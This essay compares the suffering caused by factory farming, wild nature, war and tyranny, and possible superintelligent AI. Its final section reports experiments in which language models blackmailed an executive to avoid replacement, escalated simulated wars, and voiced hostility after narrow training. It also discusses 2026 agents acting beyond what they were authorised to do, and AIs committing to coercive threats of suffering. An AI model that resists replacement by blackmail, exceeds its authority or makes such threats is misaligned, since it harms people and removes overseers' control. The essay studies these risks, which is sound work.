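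Among pigs, breeding sows suffer most. In most countries, farmers keep a pregnant sow in a crate too narrow for her to turn around. They then move her to another crate to give birth, take the piglets away after three or four weeks and inseminate her again immediately. Pregnancy lasts nearly four months, so where farmers use both crates throughout, she spends almost her entire adult life in them. The harms to her piglets are briefer but more intense. Workers cut their teeth, dock their tails and castrate most of the males, usually without anaesthetic. In sheds at 30 to 40°C, pigs cannot cool down because they don't sweat and have no mud to wallow in. Many slaughterhouses stun pigs with carbon dioxide.

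The suffering of farmed fish is harder to judge. Poor water, parasites such as sea lice and rough handling can affect them for much of their lives, which often last more than a year. But some species seem to prefer crowded tanks, and others prefer murky water to clean. The best sign of poor welfare may be how many die early. 80,000 Hours estimates that between 15 billion and a trillion do so each year, a wide range that mainly reflects how little has been measured. Slaughter is easier to assess. Workers often leave fish to suffocate in air for several minutes, or put them in ice slurry, from which some regain consciousness before they are cut. Wild-caught fish usually die without stunning as well, so a trillion or more animals a year may die in similar ways. If each took only five minutes to die, they would spend a total of over 80 billion hours dying each year.

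Shrimp farmers crush, cut or burn off the eyestalks of some breeding animals. About half of all farmed shrimp die before slaughter age, according to Rethink Priorities' *Strategies for helping farmed shrimp*.

### The trend

The number of land animals killed for meat rose continuously for 60 years and reached 83 billion in 2022, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. The total grew by 1.85% from 2023 to 2024, more than twice as fast as the human population. So most of the increase comes from people eating more animals each.

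Meat production has also shifted towards smaller animals. World output rose from 230 million tonnes in 1999 to 374 million in 2024, according to FAO figures in Protein Report's *World meat production*. Poultry rose 121%, from 66 to 146 million tonnes, while all other meat rose 39%. A tonne of live broilers is at least 400 birds, while a tonne of beef comes from a few cattle, so people who replace beef with chicken to reduce their carbon footprint usually increase the number of animals that suffer.

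Farmed fish killed each year increased nine-fold between 1990 and 2019, or nearly 8% a year. Fishcount's figures for 2020 to 2022 imply less than 3% a year, and Rethink Priorities expects slower growth still:

| Group | Killed recently | Forecast for 2033 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broilers | 76 billion | 87 billion | +15% |
| Farmed fish | 134 billion | 155 billion | +16% |
| Farmed shrimp | 440 billion | 763 billion | +73% |
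| Farmed insects | 472 billion | 4,900 billion | +943% |

Rising incomes are one reason for the increase in shrimp. The insect forecast depends almost entirely on whether companies can sell larvae as feed at a profit. Investors had put more than $2 billion into the industry since 2014, but a run of failures followed the forecast. Ÿnsect, a French mealworm company, went into liquidation in December 2025. Dustin Crummett of the Insect Institute says insects cost 2 to 10 times as much as competing animal feed, according to AgFunderNews' *Judicial liquidation for Ÿnsect as insect farming sector ‘struggles to become competitive’*. Innovafeed raised €51 million in June 2026 while cutting 60 jobs, as FW.MEDIA's *INNOVAFEED lève 51 millions d'euros tout en supprimant 60 postes* (2026) reports. Invers, another mealworm farmer, entered receivership that December, according to Boursorama's *La start-up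 Invers, spécialisée dans les vers de farine, en redressement judiciaire* (2026).

AgFunderNews' *Insect ag recalibrates after a brutal shakeout* reports that Protix, a Dutch pioneer of insect farming, is turning to Southeast Asia, where labour and energy are cheaper and the rules on what insects may eat are looser. Entobel already produces 300 to 400 tonnes of insect meal a month in Vietnam. These are the companies' own accounts, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. The low end of Rethink Priorities' range, 1.8 trillion insects killed in 2033, now looks more likely than the midpoint. Even that would be nearly four times the recent figure. If insect farming vanished, the other three groups would still grow by about 55% combined, mostly because of shrimp.

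Fewer changes are reducing total suffering than increasing it. Cage bans reduce each hen's suffering but don't by themselves reduce the number of hens. Hens in aviaries experience nearly two thirds less disabling pain than caged hens, so a worldwide cage ban could outweigh many years of growth in egg production, though it wouldn't help broilers or fish.

Plant-based substitutes and cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells, could reduce the number of animals farmed. But world meat output grew by 7 million tonnes in 2024, according to FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025). Substitutes would have to displace that much additional meat every year to hold the total steady, and they were far from doing so. *German vegan firm Planethic files for self-administration* (Bhowmik, 2026) reports that Planethic Group, a plant-based food company, applied for a form of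 insolvency in which managers keep running the firm. One insolvency doesn't show that the whole sector is failing, any more than Ÿnsect's shows that every insect farm will fail, but so far there is little evidence to support forecasts that rely on substitutes to end factory farming soon.

### Factory farming as a precedent

Writers on s-risks often cite factory farming because it is the clearest case of technology multiplying suffering that nobody intended. Breeders wanted birds that turned feed into meat quickly, and farmers wanted to house more birds per shed. Each improvement made chicken cheaper, so people bought more of it, and the harm fell on animals that could not refuse or vote. Surveys collected in Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* show that most people find common farming practices unacceptable, even where people eat a lot of meat, but factory farming has kept growing.

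The same thing could happen with digital minds. If sentient software were useful, companies would have reason to run it in enormous numbers, and it would be even less able than a hen to make anyone notice its distress.

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the general rule that technology multiplies suffering wherever the victims are useful and powerless. Suppose also that something like factory farming was almost certain to happen if the rule is true, and had a one in four chance of happening if it is false. Then this one case should raise their confidence in the rule from 20% to about 50%.

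But people chose farming because it is the worst example they could find in a long history of inventions, many of which reduced suffering. Engines replaced horses and oxen that people had worked to exhaustion, and anaesthetics made surgery bearable. So her confidence should depend on the chance that at least one major technology would go badly even if there were no general rule. If that chance is 80%, her confidence should rise only from 20% to about 24%. These numbers are invented, but choosing the worst example does weaken the evidence, and arguments from factory farming rarely allow for this.

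The spread of farming to new species is some evidence that the suffering of farmed chickens wasn't just an unlucky accident. People applied the same methods to fish, then shrimp, then insects, each time before anyone knew much about what the animals feel. Insect companies raised their $2 billion while it was an open question whether insects are sentient, and cost stopped many of them. These cases aren't independent, since they belong to one industry with one set of customers.

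A more serious doubt about the precedent is that farmers use animals that can feel because, until recently, there was no other way to make meat. They would presumably be glad to have hens that felt no pain. If future engineers can get the same work from software that feels nothing, they will have no incentive to create suffering. It is not known whether they can, and if feelings help a mind to learn, as they may in animals, sentient software could be cheaper. Farming gives good reason to think that people would tolerate suffering in digital minds, but very little reason to think that digital minds that can suffer will exist.

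Improving farms now also wouldn't necessarily make the far future better. 80,000 Hours regards factory farming as perhaps humanity's biggest current moral mistake, but guesses that work on it has no substantial effect on the very long run. Others hope that people who learn to care about hens will later care about software. Whether that is likely depends on how moral concern spreads, not on the number of hens in cages.

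### Wild animals as a yardstick

Farmed animals are a small minority of all animals. Common estimates put wild birds at around 50 billion, and insects, mites and similar creatures on land at about 10^19, or ten million trillion. The 25 trillion wild shrimp caught each year are only part of the wild shrimp population.

Many writers on wild animal suffering think that most wild animals have bad lives because most die very young. If a population is stable, each pair of parents leaves on average two offspring that survive to breed. A pair of frogs that produces 1,000 young therefore loses 998 of them, mostly to hunger, disease and predators. These deaths may be painful, and an animal that dies within days has had little time for anything pleasant.

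The argument is weaker than it looks because it counts animals rather than the time they spend alive, which is also why slaughter counts are misleading about farms. Suppose the 998 young frogs live for one day each and the two survivors for two years each. The young that die live 998 days in total, and the survivors live 1,460. Adults therefore account for most of the time frogs spend alive, even though nearly all frogs die young. To conclude that suffering predominates, one has to show either that adult life is bad too or that a day of dying is far worse than an ordinary day is good. For a fish that lays a million eggs, the young do account for most of the time lived, but it is doubtful whether a larva a few hours old can feel anything.

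Even so, nature probably causes more suffering than farming in total. At the median welfare ranges, the farmed chickens, fish, shrimp and pigs alive at any time have about the same total capacity for suffering as 30 billion people. 10^19 wild insects and mites would match that if each had a welfare range of only three billionths of a human's, about a ten-millionth of the estimate for a shrimp. If they are sentient at all, a range that small would be surprising. For their suffering to match, they would also have to spend about as large a share of their lives in pain as farmed animals do, and nobody has measured that.

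A donor who ranks sources only by expected suffering may have to put soil mites ahead of all farming, because a tiny quantity is multiplied by an enormous one. If she finds that hard to accept, she should be equally careful with calculations that multiply a tiny probability of catastrophe by an enormous number of digital minds.

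## How much suffering do war and tyranny cause, and how bad could they get?

War has far fewer victims than farming, but most of those we count are people, so the donor can weigh their pain without a welfare range. Organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026). At least 94,700 of them died in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Another 76,500 died in attacks on civilians, more than five times the previous year's figure, mainly because a paramilitary force massacred civilians after taking the Sudanese city of El Fasher. The program recorded 65 conflicts involving states, the most since its records began in 1946.

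*Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) also uses the program's data but reports more than 255,000 deaths. That difference is small compared with the changes from year to year. *Organized violence 1989–2020, with a special emphasis on Syria* (Pettersson, Davies and colleagues) reports 76,300 deaths in 2019. *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues) reports 310,000 in 2022 and 154,000 in 2023.

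Many more people are forced from their homes than are killed. At the end of 2025, 117.8 million people, or one in 70, were forcibly displaced, according to *Global Trends* (2026), the yearly report of the UN refugee agency (UNHCR). That is about 480 for every person killed that year. The total includes people who fled persecution or serious disorder as well as war, so it covers some of the harm done by tyranny. It fell by 4%, its first fall in a decade, but many of those who went home returned to ruined or dangerous places.

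UNHCR's *10 things to know about the Global Trends* (2026) gives the same total for April 2026, although a new war in the Middle East had begun in February. *UNHCR reports 129.4 million displaced and stateless people, down from 129.9* puts the number of people temporarily displaced within Iran at 3.2 million by the end of March.

### What a death count leaves out

A death toll includes a soldier killed instantly by a shell but not one whom the same shell leaves in pain for forty years. Death ends a person's suffering, so a killing adds only the pain of dying and the grief of those left behind to the total suffering. If each war death in 2025 left five people grieving badly for two years, those deaths would cause about 2.4 million years of grief.

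The Uppsala figures also cover only deaths from violence. They leave out people who starve because an army has blocked the road to their town, people who die of infections that a working hospital could have treated, and people who survive torture. Mental illness is common too. *New WHO prevalence estimates of mental disorders in conflict settings* (Charlson et al., 2019) estimates that about 22% of people in areas affected by conflict have depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. More than half of those cases are mild, and some of these people would have been ill in peacetime.

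Tyranny can cause enormous suffering while killing relatively few people. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on why certain movements commit atrocities, gives North Korea as an example. The regime has caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, but most of its 26 million people are very poor and nearly half are malnourished. The state runs prison camps where torture and forced labour are routine.

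Displacement figures capture more of this harm, since displacement can last for years. UNHCR reports that 70% of the refugees under its mandate live in groups that have been in exile for at least five years. But the figures count a Ukrainian with a flat and a job in Germany the same as someone sheltering in Darfur, and they exclude people who stay in a town under shellfire.

### How large could a war get?

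We can learn little about the largest wars from recent counts, because such wars are rare. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, collected data on deadly quarrels from about 1820 to 1945, from murders to world wars. His *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (1960) showed that quarrels with higher death tolls were steadily rarer, but the two world wars still caused about 60% of all the deaths in his data.

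Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, their sizes fit a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in size makes wars rarer by the same factor. Clauset's estimate implies a factor of about 3.4. For every 100 wars that kill at least 10,000 soldiers, we should expect about 30 that kill at least 100,000, nine that kill at least a million and two or three that kill at least 10 million. Each step up in size therefore adds about three times as many deaths as the one before. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, and in it one war can cause more deaths than all the others in the record combined.

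On an unlimited curve of this kind, the average size of a war would be infinite, so Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, capped deaths at the world's population. They studied more than 500 conflicts over two thousand years and concluded that the average of past wars is considerably lower than the true average, because most samples are too short to include the worst cases.

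The data sets differ in what they can tell us about a future war:

| Data | Coverage | What it can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppsala program | Conflicts since 1946, all deaths from organised violence since 1989 | How violent the world is now | Too short to show how often the largest wars occur |
| Richardson | Murders to world wars, about 1820–1945 | How deaths divide between small and large quarrels | Ends as nuclear weapons appear |
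| Clauset | Wars between states, 1823–2003 | Whether the pattern changed after 1945 | Omits civil wars and civilian deaths |
| Cirillo and Taleb | Large conflicts over two thousand years | How far past averages may mislead | Ancient death tolls are often guesses |

None of them can give the probability of a war fought with weapons that nobody has used on a large scale.

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued more hopefully that violence has declined over the long run, and that trade, democracy and changing attitudes to war have mostly kept the great powers from fighting one another since 1945. Cirillo and Taleb replied that their data show no trend, since gaps of many decades between the largest wars are normal. Clauset likewise found that the relative calm since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before researchers could distinguish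 it statistically from luck.

Pinker could still be right. When a test would need another century of data to detect a change, its failure to find one is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Pinker also replied to Taleb that his own book described a past decline and did not promise that it would continue. The causes he proposes for the decline are plausible, and the statistics of war sizes cannot rule them out.

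But even a donor who finds Pinker persuasive should still worry. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk of a huge war has fallen to a tenth of its old level, and a 50% chance that it hasn't changed. Her expected risk is still 55% of the old level. Pinker also measures deaths relative to population, whereas total suffering depends on how many people are hurt. The world has more than three times as many people as it did in 1945, so a war that harmed the same share of them would cause over three times as much suffering.

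A nuclear war could cause more suffering than any past war. Near the explosions, people would die of burns, injuries and radiation sickness over hours or weeks, with few hospitals left to treat them. Hunger could hurt many more. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) modelled crops and fisheries and estimated in *Nature Food* that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to starve more than 5 billion people after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. These figures depend heavily on how much soot rises above the weather, where rain can't wash it out. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated a smaller exchange between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would rise that high than earlier studies had assumed.

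### War compared with farming

Every two minutes, slaughterhouses kill as many broilers as the number of people killed by organised violence in 2025. The pain scale used for hens allows a rough comparison of duration and intensity as well as numbers. If every displaced person spent all 16 waking hours of every day in hurtful pain, at a weight of 1 per hour, each would experience 5,840 weighted hours a year, or about 0.7 trillion for all 117.8 million people. That assumption probably overstates the pain of many displaced people, but the total also has to account for everyone else whom war and tyranny hurt.

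Farmed chickens suffer about 140 trillion weighted hours a year before any adjustment for species, assuming all laying hens live in conventional cages. Multiplying by the median welfare range of 0.332 gives 46 trillion, nearly seventy times the figure for war. Adding fish, shrimp and pigs would widen the gap.

War is estimated to cause more suffering than chicken farming only if a chicken's welfare range is below about 0.5% of a human's, meaning one person counts for more than 200 chickens. Using neuron counts to estimate the welfare range gives 0.24%, which would make the suffering from war about twice that from chicken farming. If displaced people were in disabling pain all day, the threshold would rise to 5%, or 20 chickens per person. The ranking therefore depends mainly on how much a chicken can feel, and better data on war would rarely change it.

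Giving extra weight to extreme pain raises war's suffering relative to farming's by less than one might expect, because chickens experience extreme pain too. At half a minute for each broiler and three minutes for each hen, they spend about a billion hours a year in excruciating pain, or 350 million after adjusting for welfare range. If everyone killed in 2025 had spent a full day in such pain, the total would be about 6 million hours. For war to match the chickens' total, wounded and tortured people would have to account for the difference.

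The farming figure of 46 trillion weighted hours equals the suffering in a year if nearly everyone on Earth were in hurtful pain whenever they were awake. Many readers will find this equivalence hard to believe. Someone who is sure that such a world would be much worse than ours has a reason to use a lower welfare range for chickens, or to reject simply adding up the hours. Those who trust the welfare ranges can reply that people have never had to see the chickens' suffering, so their intuitions about the comparison may be unreliable.

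The same method applies to a nuclear famine. If 5 billion people starved over 60 days, in disabling pain for all their waking hours, they would endure 48 trillion weighted hours of pain, about as many as chicken farming causes in a year. At an invented probability of 1% a year, such a famine adds 0.5 trillion expected hours annually, slightly less than displacement causes now. This estimate leaves out burns, grief and decades of hardship for the survivors.

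Most farmed animals would probably starve as well, and farming might not recover for years. A donor who counted only suffering might then conclude that the war had reduced the total. Few people would accept that conclusion, and the calculation leaves out billions of lives cut short and the happiness in them. It also assumes that the society that emerged after the war would be no crueller than ours.

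### How war could cause suffering later

War may do most of its harm through its effects on survivors and their rulers. In the invented example from the start of the comparison, a catastrophe hurts 10^15 digital minds for a hundred years. If a war raised the probability of that catastrophe by one in a billion, it would add 10^8 years of expected suffering. That is nearly as much as 117.8 million displaced people would experience in a year if they suffered at the same intensity. Nobody can measure such a small change in probability, so the argument depends on whether war makes later catastrophes more likely.

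Besides encouraging the hatred and threats that Baumann describes, war and instability can help cruel people take power. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, by Althaus and Baumann, focuses on people who are highly narcissistic, manipulative, psychopathic or sadistic. Disorder favours such people because anyone reluctant to betray or murder rivals is at a disadvantage where the rule of law has collapsed.

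Althaus and Baumann point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who had many of these traits and presided over some of the worst atrocities in history. They expect such leaders to take more risks, make threats more readily and reject compromise, which makes further wars more likely. One study they cite found that US presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. In the worst case, a dictator might win control of the world and cause a lock-in, a state of affairs that lasts a very long time. Advanced AI could make this easier, even if it did exactly what its ruler wanted.

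The historical evidence that cruel leaders cause atrocities is weaker than the best-known cases suggest. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders whose rule ended in disaster and overlook it in those who did well. Power may also make people cruel, in which case choosing different leaders would help less. Extremist ideologies and political instability might explain both the rise of these leaders and the atrocities. Althaus and Baumann raise most of these objections and are only somewhat confident that such leaders worsen the long-term future. They still think personality matters, at least in autocracies, because some people who rose to power in them, like Gorbachev, governed far less brutally than others.

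It is also unclear what anyone can do about it. Althaus and Baumann propose tests for these traits that candidates could not cheat, but nobody has developed one, and the most dangerous people tend to go undiagnosed. *What is malevolence?* says such people can be hard to recognise, partly because someone with dark traits can also hold moral convictions. Constitutions already limit rulers' power for similar reasons. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* lists the problem as "sometimes recommended", with fewer known opportunities than its top priorities.

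Later work looks at beliefs as well as personality. The essay on ideological fanaticism defines it as being absolutely certain, dividing the world into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and being willing to use any means. Unlike a sadist, who hurts people because he enjoys it, a fanatic may hurt them because he thinks it is right. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* notes that the "wrongdoers" whom fanatics want to punish may include most of humanity. A fanatical leader can also recruit ordinary people who would never torture anyone for pleasure.

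The essay examines 116 episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800, each with more than 100,000 deaths. The distribution is again heavy-tailed, with the ten worst episodes causing 68% of the 266 million deaths. The essay classes fanaticism as a major driver of eight of those ten, all except the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo. It leaves out accidental famines because it aims to study what people do on purpose. That makes sense for predicting what a fanatic would do with better technology, but it is a large omission for measuring past suffering, because unintended famines hurt people just as much.

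In a survey of 1,084 people in six countries, some respondents said all three of the following: that we should create hell if it didn't exist, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. They made up 11–14% of respondents in the US, the UK and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. This is some evidence that the wish for endless punishment is not confined to a few dictators. But the sample averages only about 180 people per country, careless answers can inflate small percentages, and agreeing with a statement is far from acting on it.

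The most serious objection to *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* came from an Indonesian sociologist, who pointed out in the comments that Western governments which saw themselves as rational and liberal had supported the 1965–66 massacres in Indonesia, which killed between 500,000 and a million people. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism had largely driven the killings and that liberal principles condemn them. Another commenter compared this reply to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a claim by redefining its terms, arguing that Marxists can excuse communist atrocities in the same way.

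The author answered that democracies have courts, elections and a free press that can expose and correct their crimes, whereas one-party states remove such checks by design. That is a good argument for checks on power, but it doesn't fully support the count of eight in ten. If a government can be called fanatical just because it joined in a massacre, the count partly reflects how the word is used. The finding that totalitarian regimes caused about 60% of the deaths is less affected by this problem, because researchers can classify a regime by its institutions without first judging why it killed people.

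Even if war usually brings worse rulers, it could still reduce suffering in the long run. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that the Second World War may have made the world more stable by leading to the United Nations. This uncertainty makes it hard to estimate how much later suffering preventing a war would avoid. Knutsson suggests helping victims of war in ways that also prevent further conflict, which would relieve suffering now even if it had little effect on the far future.

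## How could superintelligent AI cause suffering, and how likely is it?

Superintelligent AI could create new beings that suffer, whereas war hurts beings that already exist. Most of the suffering that researchers fear from such an AI would happen in digital minds, although some of the proposed routes would also hurt people and animals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that AI could destroy civilisation without being conscious or hostile, for example because it pursues a goal its makers didn't intend, or because rival organisations rush to deploy it. The paper is about extinction and collapse, but AI could also cause suffering without hostility, just as farmers cage hens without hating them.

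### Suffering as a by-product

A superintelligent AI with a large project, such as building power stations around thousands of stars, would probably split the work, perhaps among billions of smaller programs that each steer a robot or solve part of a problem. Sotala and Gloor, following Tomasik, call such programs "suffering subroutines" if they can suffer. Pain is widespread among animals, presumably because it makes them avoid damage, and it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI might therefore build its programs to feel pain so that they avoid damage too.

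These workers might feel very little happiness to offset their pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on a psychological theory that fear and disgust each prompt a specific response, while joy encourages play, which builds skills and friendships. An AI that supplied everything its workers needed and required only obedience would find their fear more useful than their joy.

This route needs four assumptions: software can suffer, suffering is useful or hard to leave out, the AI doesn't care enough to avoid it, and the AI runs enormous numbers of programs that suffer. The second seems the most doubtful, since software that feels nothing might do the same work. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", steering by differences between greater and lesser pleasure and never suffering. DiGiovanni thinks an s-risk of this kind is unlikely if such minds are very easy to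 design. If they take some extra effort, an indifferent AI might not design them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar point, that the efficient solution might happen to involve suffering.

Nobody knows how complex a program must be before it can suffer. If a very simple algorithm is enough, an AI could run vast numbers of suffering programs by accident. If suffering requires something specific, such as a model of oneself as a lasting subject, such accidents would be rarer.

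Even an AI that wanted to prevent suffering might decide that doing so would take too long. Sotala and Gloor mention an estimate that each second of delay in colonising space means losing 10^14 potential lives. Suppose an AI wants to maximise happiness minus suffering, accepts this estimate, and would need one day to redesign its workers so that they don't suffer. Waiting would mean losing 86,400 × 10^14, or nearly 10^19, happy lives, so the AI would send the suffering workers into space without waiting unless their suffering outweighed the happiness in all of those lives.

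Suffering could also be a by-product of simulations. An AI might simulate people to predict how they would react to something, or rerun the evolution of life to estimate how common other civilisations are. A rough simulation of a crowd contains nobody who can suffer. But more detail can make the predictions more accurate, and at some point the simulated brains might do everything real brains do. If that is enough for sentience, the simulated creatures would feel hunger and fear. A rerun of evolution would contain as much predation and disease as the original, and removing them would spoil the results. Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime".

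This route depends on whether good predictions need that much detail. Traffic engineers predict jams without modelling what each driver feels, and a superintelligent AI should be better at finding such shortcuts. It would also have little reason to rerun a history once it had its answer, but it would need workers for as long as the project lasted. Worker programs therefore seem the more likely source of suffering on an astronomical scale, provided that suffering is useful to them.

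### Spite and revenge

An agent is spiteful if it will accept a loss to make someone else worse off. DiGiovanni suggests that training could produce spite in AI systems much as evolution produced it in people. Suppose developers train agents in pairs and keep whichever scores higher. An agent can do something that lowers its own score by 1 point and its rival's by 3. This gains it 2 points relative to its rival, so over many rounds the developers end up keeping agents that hurt their rivals. If they kept the agents with the highest total scores instead, the same behaviour would make an agent less likely to be kept.

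A taste for revenge can also arise because it deters attacks. Each act of revenge leaves an agent worse off, but others are less likely to attack an agent that they know always retaliates. An agent can therefore benefit from being vengeful without ever having to take revenge.

Language models might also pick up these tendencies from human writing, which is full of grudges and threats. DiGiovanni's example is Bing's chatbot, which made vengeful remarks to users in 2023. But a program that writes like an angry person doesn't necessarily have any lasting wish to hurt people. To cause an s-risk, a spiteful disposition would have to survive all the later training that developers use to remove hostility, and the AI would then have to gain enough power to act on it. (An AI might also want to create suffering because of a near miss, in which its goals are almost what its makers intended.)

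### Conflict and threats

AI systems that have no wish to hurt anyone might still fight each other. Fighting wastes resources, so two rational opponents should both prefer a deal that gives each side what it could expect to win, without the losses of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to find such a deal. DiGiovanni expects Fearon's answers to apply to AI systems, to the extent that they behave like rational players in a game.

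Suppose two AIs both claim resources worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning everything, and each loses 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to each of them, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40.

Fearon's first explanation is private information. Each side knows its own strength better than its opponent does, and each has a reason to exaggerate it. If A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 60%, A expects 70 from a fight and B expects 50. No division of 100 can give both sides what they expect. They could compare their evidence, but either might lie, and a side that reveals a secret weapon may lose its advantage.

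Deals can also fail because neither side can commit to keeping them. Suppose A is growing so quickly that by next year it would be certain to win a fight. A offers to split the resources equally forever, but B knows that A could later take nearly everything and nobody could stop it. If B cares enough about the future, it will fight now, while fighting is still worth 40 to it.

Fearon's third explanation is that the prize may be impossible to divide. For example, the two AIs might be fighting over a computer system that only one of them can control. Fearon found this explanation less convincing than the other two because the winner can usually compensate the loser with something else.

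*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. A government can count its rival's planes and missiles, but it can't measure how capable the rival's AI is, and it may not know that hackers have compromised its own weapons. Both sides could therefore enter a war expecting to win. If one expects the other to gain a decisive lead, it also has a reason to strike first. Rendall and his co-authors note that Fearon himself doubts that even superintelligent AI could disarm a nuclear power, because countermeasures would be available. But a government that feared losing its deterrent might still be quick to attack in a crisis.

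AI systems might be better than governments at avoiding war. If two of them could inspect each other's code, they might be able to prove their intentions. However, the ability to make binding commitments would also make threats more credible.

Suppose that A wants something from B that is worth 30 to each of them. B cares about suffering and A does not. A threatens to create suffering that B would consider as bad as losing 50, while A would lose only 1 by creating it. If B refused, A would gain nothing by going ahead, so B could safely ignore an ordinary threat. A therefore changes its own code so that it will automatically carry out the threat if B refuses.

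B can't check the code, and a bluffer would make the same claim, so B thinks there is only a 40% chance that the threat is real. B therefore expects to lose 0.4 × 50, or 20, by refusing, and 30 by giving in. It refuses, and A's code makes a great many minds suffer, although neither AI wanted that. A loses 1 and B loses 50.

A could reasonably make the threat even if it saw only a 5% chance that B would pay, because it could expect to gain 0.05 × 30 and lose 0.95 × 1, for a profit of 0.55. B would have paid if it had known the threat was real. It would also have paid if A had asked for 15, but A couldn't do that if the prize could not be divided. B had another reason to refuse, because A couldn't credibly promise not to ask for more later.

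The example only works because B cares about suffering. If B cared only about running factories, A would threaten its factories instead, and there might be no victims. Sotala and Gloor warn that an AI safety measure could create a similar problem. If developers gave an AI the backup goal of reducing suffering, other AIs would have a reason to create suffering to blackmail it.

### Which routes need digital minds to be sentient?

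Worker programs and simulations can contain suffering only if software can feel. The other routes could hurt people and animals directly:

| Route | What it assumes | Needs sentient software? | Could hurt people and animals directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker programs | Suffering is useful or costly to remove | Yes | No |
| Simulations | Accurate predictions need very detailed minds | Yes | No |
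| Spite and revenge | Training produces a lasting wish to harm | No | Yes |
| Conflict and threats | AIs or states can't reach a deal they trust | No | Yes |
| Loss of control without malice | The AI's goals conflict with human survival | No | Yes, mainly through death and deprivation |

Sentient software could still greatly increase the scale of suffering. If an AI kept 8 billion people in disabling pain for all their waking hours, they would suffer about 470 trillion weighted hours a year, ten times the estimate for chicken farming. That would be worse than anything in human history. But an s-risk has to exceed all suffering on Earth so far, including that of wild animals over hundreds of millions of years. An AI with only biological victims would have to keep them in pain for a very long time or breed far more of them to reach that level.

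Digital victims would be much easier to multiply. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions about them, describes how they could quickly copy themselves and outnumber people. A donor who is sure that software can't feel should therefore ignore the first two rows of the table and expect much less suffering from the others. She would still have reason to worry about AI, but less reason to think its victims would vastly outnumber farmed animals.

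Human extinction would not be an s-risk by itself. Scaling the nuclear famine estimate up to 8 billion deaths gives about 77 trillion weighted hours, less than chicken farming causes in two years. If extinction has a 5% probability, the expected total is about 4 trillion weighted hours, or roughly what chicken farming causes in one month. Like the famine estimate, this leaves out the lives cut short or prevented.

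### What experiments and incidents show

Researchers can't test a superintelligent AI, but they have put language models into small conflicts. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. After its partner betrayed it once, GPT-4 betrayed that partner for the rest of the game, even when the partner went back to cooperating. Two players that behave this way could turn one mistake into a permanent conflict. The researchers could change how GPT-4 played by giving it more information about its partner.

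In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of rival countries. All five escalated the simulated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases the models used nuclear weapons.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models access to the emails of an invented company. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The experiment shows that a model can come up with a threat without anyone suggesting it. The percentages don't measure how often models would use blackmail in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately left them few other ways to avoid replacement.

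None of these experiments measured spite. The blackmailing models stood to gain from their threats, and no model gave anything up just to hurt someone. An experiment on training comes closer. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the training examples included an innocent reason for the flaws, such as a lesson on computer security. Narrow training can therefore make a model hostile in ways its developers didn't intend, though producing hostile text is very different from having a stable wish to cause suffering. Developers have also replaced the models in all four experiments with newer ones, so we can infer little about current systems from the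 exact figures.

More direct evidence about control has since come from outside the laboratory, when agents at several AI companies acted beyond what their developers had authorised in 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes recent agents as acting "autonomously and maliciously" and compares them to the rogue AI that some researchers fear. It also cites the International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, but that report appeared in February, before the summer's incidents. To escape control permanently, an AI would need to plan over long periods, hide what it was doing, gain access to important systems and resist attempts to shut it down.

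The incidents show that developers' limits on their agents can fail in practice, which is a good reason to take loss of control more seriously. They show very little about suffering. An agent that breaks into a computer to finish its task may not care whether it hurts anyone. We also can't tell from its behaviour whether software can feel or whether a superintelligent AI would find suffering useful.

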